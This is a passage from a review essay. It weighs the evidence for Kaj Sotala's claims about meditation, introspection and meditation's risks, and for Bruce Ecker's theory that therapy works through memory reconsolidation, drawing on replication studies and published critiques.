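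Experienced meditators also scored higher on a test of introspection in *Meditation Experience Predicts Introspective Accuracy*, a 2012 study. Accuracy rose steeply with early experience and then levelled off, as happens with many skills, and no novice was highly accurate. However, the researchers tested everyone only once, and people who are good at introspection may be more likely to keep meditating.

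Most later work measures perception of the body, for example by asking people to count their heartbeats without taking their pulse. *Mindfulness and Objective Measures of Body Awareness* (2025) combined 41 studies with 2,411 participants. The correlation between mindfulness and accuracy was 0.13, so one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. A new study's result would be expected to fall between -0.36 and 0.62, so even the direction is uncertain. Most of the effect came from long-term meditators and indirect measures, and many of the studies were of low quality.

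People's reports about their bodies change more reliably. *A meta-analysis of the effects of mindfulness meditation training on self-reported interoception* (Treves, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 29 randomised trials with 2,191 participants. People who learned to meditate rated their awareness of their bodies about 0.31 standard deviations higher than control groups did. Treves and colleagues suggest that training may mainly change people's attitudes to bodily sensations, rather than how accurately they perceive them. They also found no sign that longer courses or more practice led to larger gains. If meditation trained perception itself, more practice should improve it, but most of the courses lasted about eight weeks, so an effect of course length would be hard to detect.

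In a doctoral thesis, *Exploration of psychological and psychophysiological change mechanisms modulated by mindfulness training*, Villar (2026) compared a standard mindfulness course with a control group. The course did not improve heartbeat counting, but it did improve interoceptive metacognition, which is roughly a person's insight into how well they perceive their own body. That insight is closer to what Sotala has in mind than heartbeat counting is.

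None of these tests is ideal for his hypothesis. He claims that meditators get better at tracking their thoughts and assumptions, which someone could do while still being very bad at counting heartbeats. The weak results for bodily accuracy therefore don't refute this claim, but they give little support to the idea that meditation sharpens inner perception in general.

The evidence that meditation helps people is better. In the trials that Treves and colleagues pooled, distress fell by about 0.28 standard deviations relative to controls. Villar's participants improved on stress, distress and anxiety. But meditation could produce these benefits in many ways, and few studies have tried to distinguish them. *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Depressive Symptoms* (Knep and Shires, 2025) reviewed research on mindfulness, depression and bodily awareness, and found only one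 study that directly tested whether bodily awareness explained the benefit.

Villar tested competing explanations and found that acceptance, a willingness to let experiences be without judging or reacting to them, accounted for the fall in distress better than attention did. This fits Sotala's explanation of why a represented anxiety is easier to bear, but it doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs changed. To test that, a trial would have to record people's specific emotional beliefs beforehand, then check whether meditators notice more contradictions in them than a control group does, and whether the beliefs in which they notice contradictions are the ones that change.

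### Can meditators' reports be trusted?

Without such trials, much of the case rests on what meditators say. *Awakening / Enlightenment / PNSE*, a LessWrong post whose author admits to only several hours of lifetime practice, argues for caution about these reports. Most people whose sense of self has lastingly changed through meditation are glad it did, but someone who had brainwashed themselves into caring only about paperclips would be just as glad. People also report seeing the true nature of things at one stage, and later decide that they were wrong then but are right now. The author agrees with meditators that the ordinary sense of an inner controller is inaccurate, but gives separate arguments for that.

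These examples concern drastic changes, but even an everyday report of one's mental state can be partly a guess. In an experiment described in *Introspective Access or Retrospective Inference?*, researchers secretly delayed some of the targets that 111 participants were responding to. The participants reported more mind wandering after the delays, apparently because they took their own timing as evidence that their minds had drifted. A meditator who says "I was distracted just then" may be making a similar inference.

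Sotala quotes a similar objection from the philosopher Evan Thompson, who argues that Buddhist meditation leads people to have certain experiences and to interpret them in ways that confirm Buddhist doctrine. Sotala accepts that no one meditates without some framework, but replies that he came to believe several claims he had dismissed, sometimes through practice aimed at something else. He adds that similar reports from many meditators need explaining whether or not their theories are true. He therefore describes what they report in terms of brain mechanisms that others can test. This is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, but he built the model to fit the reports, so their agreement with it can't also count as a test of the model.

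The November post sets enlightenment aside as a separate topic. In 2020, Sotala began a series on insight meditation, in which the meditator looks more at how the mind constructs experience than at what any particular thought is about, like someone stepping up to a painting to see the brush strokes. The series offers a non-mystical explanation of what Buddhists call impermanence, no-self and unsatisfactoriness.

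### Shutting thoughts out

Sotala assumes that evolution limited people's introspective awareness because it has drawbacks as well as benefits. Fear exists partly to make people act fast, and someone who stops to observe their fear will react more slowly. Intense emotion tends to shut down introspective awareness even in experienced meditators. A person who notices more will also notice more reminders of traumatic memories, and may need professional help if the memories surface too early. Advanced meditators have told Sotala that they can no longer ignore their conscience, and some have had to give up eating animal products or telling white lies.

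Long practice in concentration carries almost the opposite risk. Meditators learn to concentrate partly by noticing that resting their attention on one thing feels better than jumping between many. From this they can also learn to exclude whatever is unpleasant.

Sotala was once so anxious about some work that he would normally have been unable to start it. He let himself observe how painful it was when his attention swung between the work and the wish to avoid it, and how much better he felt whenever he focused on the work. After a while the anxiety left his consciousness completely. He got the work done, but the process felt "internally violent". He still uses the technique occasionally, with care.

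Blocking an anxious subagent from the workspace is close to the opposite of integration, though the two could look the same from outside. The subagent may have had a good reason to object, but other subsystems can no longer learn what it predicts. Its prediction also can't be corrected if it is wrong, so the belief behind the anxiety remains unchanged. A meditator who feels calm may therefore have resolved a conflict or only lost awareness of one side of it.

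Sotala considers *The Mind Illuminated* generally safe until around the sixth of its ten stages, and advises caution from then on. At about that stage he had noticed that he could exclude parts of his mind, and a friend who had reached stage ten also thought the difficulty arose there. A teacher of the system told him that people who try to suppress their desires with it usually just stop progressing or fall back to an earlier stage. Outside formal practice, he prefers to observe his mind without interfering, or to use IFS.

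In a later comment, Sotala wrote that he had been at about stage six when he published the post, but that concentration practice had since stopped working for him. Whenever he tried it again, he was at stage two or three and reached four only briefly. This resembles what the teacher described, but Sotala says he has only guesses about why it happened.

### How often meditation does harm

*The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation*, a 2026 study protocol, cites estimates that 31% to 58% of meditators have had intense, unpleasant experiences, and that about 9% have had trouble functioning as a result. These figures come from surveys that asked people to look back over their practice, and they don't show how many would have had similar troubles without meditating.

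In *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices*, Simonsson, Jiwani and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 5,049 adults in the United States and Britain to meditate or use the internet as usual for five or ten minutes. Overall, 4.1% reported a distressing experience, and meditators were no more likely to report one than internet users (odds ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.47). Meditators were less likely to end up in a worse mood.

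Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, analysed two trials of a meditation app among people who were already distressed. In the first, 27.9% of 315 students reported at least one adverse experience over two weeks, and 6.7% said it had impaired their ability to function. In the second, 10.1% of 396 adults reported an adverse experience, and 3% reported impairment. Participants in the second trial who took the app's lessons but skipped its guided meditations reported adverse experiences at a similar rate, which suggests that meditation wasn't the cause. But they chose to skip the meditations, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

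These findings are reassuring for beginners, but they provide much less evidence about the advanced practice that worries Sotala, which takes far longer than ten minutes or two weeks to reach. Distress questionnaires would also be poor at detecting the problem he describes, because a meditator who had learned to shut out unpleasant thoughts would probably report less distress.

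## Does the evidence show that therapy rewrites emotional memories?

*Unlocking the Emotional Brain* combines three claims: reactivating a memory can make it changeable, a prediction mismatch is what unlocks it, and lasting change in therapy happens this way. Each claim needs its own evidence. Even if a drug removed a rat's fear of a tone exactly as the theory predicts, that result would not explain why Richard began to speak at meetings.

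### Can a recalled memory be altered?

In 2000, the neuroscientists Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux taught rats to fear a tone by following it with an electric shock. A day later they played the tone again without a shock, then injected the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, with a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. When the rats next heard the tone, they showed much less fear. Rats given the drug without this reminder stayed afraid. According to Ecker, the drug also had no effect in early studies of this kind if researchers waited six hours after the reminder to inject it.

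Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, give the standard interpretation that the reminder returned the memory to an unstable state and the brain needed new proteins to store it again. They add that some researchers instead think an animal that stops showing fear may still have the memory but be unable to retrieve it.

The main rival explanation for lost fear is extinction. If an animal hears the tone many times without a shock, its fear gradually declines. But the fear tends to come back after a delay, in a different place, or after an unexpected shock. The usual explanation is that extinction leaves the old memory intact and adds a second one, "this tone is safe", tied to the time and place of training. When the setting changes, the old memory triggers the fear again. If reconsolidation has changed the original memory, the fear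 should not return.

This contrast is useful but not exact. *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* treats extinction purely as competition between memories, but *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* points out that extinguished fear usually returns only in part. Extinction also seems to weaken some of the synapses that support the fear, so it may partly revise the original memory. The drug effect may also be less dependable than the published animal experiments suggest. *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* reports evidence of publication bias in research on animals that learn to fear a place, meaning that successful experiments are published more often than failed ones.

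### Reminders before extinction in people

Therapists change memories with experiences rather than injections, so a behavioural version of the experiment is more relevant to them. In 2009, Marie Monfils and colleagues gave rats one reminder of a feared cue, then extinction training within the next six hours, while the memory was supposedly still open to change. The fear did not return a month later, in a new place, or after unexpected shocks, but it did return in rats that had extinction training outside that period.

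Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported a similar result in people in 2010. Participants saw blue and yellow squares, and one colour sometimes came with a mild shock to the wrist. The next day, one group saw that colour once without a shock, waited ten minutes, and then went through extinction. A second group waited six hours instead, and a third went through extinction without a reminder. On the third day, fear had returned in the second and third groups but not in the first. A year later, the researchers gave some of the participants unexpected shocks and found the same difference.

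This is the kind of evidence that Coherence Therapy needs, since new experience seemed to replace an old fear without drugs. Chalkia and colleagues tried to repeat it. They registered their plan in advance and compared ten-minute reminders with ordinary extinction. They measured fear by how much participants' skin conducted electricity, which rises with sweating. They recruited 246 people and analysed 124, with 62 in each group, at least two and a half times the original group size. The study had a 90% chance of detecting a benefit somewhat smaller than the one Schiller's team had reported.

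Fear returned in both groups, rising by 0.21 on a standardised scale in the group with the reminder and by 0.16 in the group without it. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). Unexpected shocks also brought fear back equally in both groups.

Chalkia's team also found that Schiller's team had misreported which participants they excluded. When Chalkia's team applied the published rules, they had to exclude far more people than the original paper reported. Schiller and colleagues published a correction in 2018, explaining that they had judged the skin responses by eye while collecting and analysing the data. Even the corrected rules didn't fit all their decisions: the original analysis included three people who should have been excluded and left out nine who met the rules. When researchers can decide whom to exclude after looking at the data, a small study can show a difference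 by chance, though this doesn't prove that the original result was false.

Other attempts have had mixed results. Oyarzún, Lopez-Barroso and colleagues (2012), in *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation*, used unpleasant sounds instead of shocks and obtained a result like Schiller's. In *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size and skin conductance*, researchers repeated an 18-person study with up to 68 people. They trained participants to fear two cues and gave a reminder of only one, but fear of both came back to the same degree.

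*From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* cites a 2016 meta-analysis that found a small-to-moderate benefit of the reminder in people, about 0.40 standard deviations, but no significant benefit for fear in animals. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if small studies that found no benefit had gone unpublished. The meta-analysis also came out before Chalkia's replication.

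A reduction in fear may not show reconsolidation. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* reports that a reminder before extinction reduced fear in the short term as well as later. In an experiment with 75 adults, the researchers used stimulation to disrupt activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control, and found that the short-term effect depended on normal activity there. They concluded that the short-term and long-term effects probably have different causes. If so, a person can lose a fear soon after recalling it without the memory having been rewritten.

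There is good evidence that interfering with an animal's brain after a reminder can make a learned fear disappear, though the effect may be less reliable than the literature suggests. The evidence that ordinary experience can do the same in people is much weaker, and juxtaposition relies on ordinary experience.

### Is surprise what unlocks a memory?

Ecker argues that many researchers have misunderstood how memories become changeable. He credits a 2004 study by María Pedreira and colleagues with showing that a reminder alone is not enough and that the animal must also be surprised. He counts at least thirty later studies that support this finding. He thinks the animals in the early experiments were surprised too, but that nobody noticed at the time.

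Researchers at the University of Amsterdam tested the idea by varying the amount of surprise. Their participants learned that a shock followed a certain picture every second time it appeared. The next day, the researchers showed the picture without a shock once, twice or four times. People expected the first picture to come without a shock. The second was a surprise because a shock was due, and four in a row produced several surprises. Everyone then took propranolol, a blood-pressure drug thought to interfere with storing emotional memories again. On the third day, only the people who had seen the picture twice had lost their fear. Apparently, either too little or too much surprise left the memory closed to change.

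The same laboratory later repeated the experiment with 91 students, but the drug showed no sign of working in any group. The result is hard to interpret, because on the third day participants responded about as strongly to a picture that had never come with a shock as to the threatening one. The researchers had also used different pictures and explained the pattern of shocks more clearly than before. On average, the second missing shock didn't lower people's expectation of being shocked again, so the attempt to surprise them may have failed. But the 13 people whose expectations did fall lost no more fear than the others.

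If the first Amsterdam result is right, it is also a problem for Coherence Therapy. Richard's therapist described the two beliefs side by side at least four times. According to Ecker, the first juxtaposition unlocks the schema and the repetitions rewrite it, but in Amsterdam repeated surprises seemed to prevent the change. The two procedures are too different for this result to refute Ecker's explanation, but it does mean that the experiments give therapists no clear guidance on how often to repeat a juxtaposition.

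Ecker would answer that what counts as a surprise depends on exactly what a person has learned, which he calls "mismatch relativity". This is sensible, since nobody can contradict an expectation without knowing what it is. But it also lets a critic explain any failed experiment afterwards by saying that the surprise was the wrong kind or size.

The Schiller experiment illustrates the problem. During training in Chalkia's version, the shock came with only 6 of the 16 threatening squares, so one square without a shock should hardly have surprised anyone. Ecker suggests that a ten-minute pause after a reminder can violate a person's learned expectations, but Chalkia's participants had the same pause and their fear came back. To make the theory testable, researchers would have to measure surprise as it happens and use it to predict whose fear will return.

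### Treating people who have real traumas

Fears created in the laboratory are a day old and concern coloured squares. *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation* describes a trial in which Alain Brunet and colleagues worked with traumatic memories instead. Participants recalled a traumatic event and then took either propranolol or a placebo. A week later, they imagined the event while the researchers recorded their heart rate and skin conductance. Those who had taken propranolol reacted less strongly.

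Later studies without a placebo found similar effects. Brunet's comparison suggests that the drug made a difference, but it doesn't show that recalling the trauma first was necessary, because no group took propranolol without recalling anything. A weaker bodily reaction after a week also does not establish lasting recovery.

*A paradigm shift in the treatment of emotional memory disorders* (2023), a review by researchers who use drugs to disrupt reconsolidation, is hopeful about the field but concludes that the conditions for success in the clinic are "largely unknown". It adds that any one way of reactivating a memory is unlikely to work for everyone. Ecker prefers experience to drugs, partly because a client can learn something from it. That may be a good reason to choose his method, but it also means a successful drug trial would not show that juxtaposition works.

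### One explanation for every therapy

The broadest claim is that therapies as different as psychoanalysis and CBT all produce lasting change through reconsolidation. Richard Lane, a psychiatrist at the University of Arizona, and three psychologists defend a version of this claim in *Memory reconsolidation, emotional arousal, and the process of change in psychotherapy* (Lane, Ryan et al., 2015). They propose that a troubling memory has three linked components: memories of particular events, general rules drawn from them, and emotional responses. Someone might remember several betrayals, believe that people are untrustworthy, and feel afraid when anyone gets close. Different therapies start with different components, but a change in one can spread to the others.

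On their account, therapy has to reactivate the old memory and give the person a new emotional experience while that memory is open to change. The person then has to practise new ways of behaving in many settings. They insist that therapy transforms the whole memory structure, including the memory of the original event, rather than just adding a new memory.

This resembles Ecker's theory, but the 2015 article does not require a mismatch, and Lane (2020) still wrote that memories become malleable "whenever they are recalled". Ecker objects that the experiments on surprise have disproved this. He thinks Lane's therapy works anyway, because a corrective experience contradicts what the client expects. Ecker also differs in holding that the interpretation changes while the memory of the event survives.

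They disagree about emotion too. Ecker describes a woman in her fifties whose lifelong anger went back to her grandfather's sexual abuse of her when she was six. She had concluded that the world was unfair because this had happened only to her. Her therapist had her set this belief beside a fact she already knew, that such abuse is widespread. By Ecker's account, the anger disappeared for good. The fact had carried no strong emotion for her before, and Ecker estimates that probably more than half of the juxtapositions he has guided used facts like this. He concludes that the belief changes first and the feeling follows, but this depends on a therapist's impression of the order of events within a second or so.

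*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 2015 article with dozens of short commentaries, many of them friendly. In *Let's be skeptical about reconsolidation and emotional arousal in therapy*, Patihis (2015) questioned whether emotional arousal causes improvement and whether therapists can use reconsolidation research to alter memories. Earlier therapies had relied on intense emotion or distorted people's memories, and their supporters had also been too optimistic too soon. The worry about distortion applies especially to Lane's version, which says therapy alters the memory of what happened.

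Other critics pointed out that most of the experiments had tested rats' fear of electric shocks, which is very different from the rich personal memories people bring to therapy. Some also doubted that all lasting change needs reconsolidation, since a new memory might compete with the old one instead. Ecker and his co-authors wrote a commentary about the missing mismatch. Lane and colleagues replied that the two models were highly compatible and that further research should establish when reconsolidation works best. Their reply plays down the disagreement between the models, but proponents of both still have to show that what happens in rats also happens in therapy.

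Sotala couldn't find a direct review of *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, so he read the article, the commentaries and the reply instead. He agreed with the critics on the main point, that experiments had shown something like reconsolidation exists, but only in narrow conditions, and that its connection to therapy was plausible but speculative. The later failed experiments in people suggest he was right to be cautious.

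Sotala still found the book's model "tentatively promising" because it explained things he had noticed before reading it. For example, he had sometimes let his social anxiety stay active, without believing it or pushing it away, while he talked to people. If nothing bad happened, the anxiety weakened. Either reconsolidation or extinction could explain this.

### What the signs of erasure can prove

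Nobody can observe a client's synapses, so Ecker infers reconsolidation from signs that an emotional memory has been erased. He says no other known form of neuroplasticity can produce these signs. If he is right, every recovery that shows them is evidence for his theory.

The weak point is the word "known". A competing memory stops suppressing the old fear when the setting changes, but a person who has learned in many settings that something is safe may rarely encounter one where the fear returns. The practice Lane recommends would strengthen a competing memory just as well as a rewritten one. Laboratory researchers also try hard to bring a fear back, using new rooms and unexpected shocks. Asking a client about the old fear in the same office where they lost it is a much easier test to pass.

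Ecker's better argument is about timing. His example is Jason, a man in his fifties who had changed jobs every two or three years all his adult life. Jason discovered that he expected any long career to crush him the way a factory job had crushed his father. Becoming aware of this belief did not weaken it. In the third session, Ecker reminded him of teachers he admired at a special education school, who had stayed in one career for years and loved it. Jason soon called his old expectation "a phony" and was upset that it had shaped his whole life. When he came back six years later about a relationship problem, he had been in the same teaching job for most of that time and still liked it.

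Six years is a much better follow-up than one or two sessions. The timing also gives some reason to doubt that empathy and trust were enough, since Jason had both before the belief changed. But it doesn't distinguish reconsolidation from competing learning, because the juxtaposition gave him new knowledge as well as supposedly unlocking the old belief. We also don't need a theory of memory erasure to explain every abrupt change of mind. For example, someone who learns that an insulting message was meant for somebody else may stop feeling hurt at once.

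A fairer test would give all clients the same contradictory knowledge, some while the old belief was active and others a day later, when the memory should be stable again. If reconsolidation matters, the first group's improvement should last longer. There would be much less reason to expect this difference if therapy worked through ordinary learning alone.

### Case studies and trials

Ecker reports that he and his colleagues have seen Coherence Therapy end problems ranging from panic attacks to procrastination, but he calls the published accounts "anecdotal". He wants independent evaluators to watch recorded sessions and judge, by fixed criteria, whether the steps took place and whether the signs of erasure followed. In his own first test, he examined four published cases from other kinds of therapy and found the steps in all of them.

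However, he had chosen those cases because the clients had changed profoundly. To learn whether the steps cause change, he would also need cases in which therapists carried out the steps and the clients did not change. Ecker says that a juxtaposition can occur without the client noticing or mentioning it, which makes it even easier to find one in a successful case. The second edition of *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* has the same limitation. Ecker and colleagues present 26 cases in which major symptoms, including depression, compulsive eating and alcohol abuse, ended decisively, so the cases show how therapists use the method but not how often it fails.

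Readers have also disputed what counts as success. One stopped reading the first edition in anger over Susan, a client treated for panic attacks with eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), in which people recall a distressing memory while following a moving object with their eyes. The reader thought the book counted her as cured even though she still had panic attacks afterwards. Sotala checked his copy and took it to say that she had one more attack before they stopped. The reader looked again and found that the book called the last attack "mild" but did not describe any period in which someone had confirmed that she had none. If so, the account cannot show that the attacks had ended.

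The same reader later had success with Coherence Therapy and recommended the book. Another admired the theory but got little help from a Coherence Therapy practitioner, and suspected that the therapist was only going through the motions. That reader may be right, but we can't learn much about the theory or the technique from such reports if we count every success as support for the theory and blame every failure on poor technique.

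Randomised trials would help because they would include the failures too. Ecker's 2020 chapter does not rely on any randomised trial of Coherence Therapy. He argues that the usual framework for trials is a poor fit because it tests a fixed procedure, while his therapists must adapt their techniques to each client. But a trial could still let therapists adapt. Once clients had identified the belief behind their problem, researchers could randomly assign them to begin juxtaposition immediately or after several more sessions of supportive conversation. Ecker predicts that the signs of erasure will appear only after juxtaposition, and assessors who did not know which clients had received it could test this.
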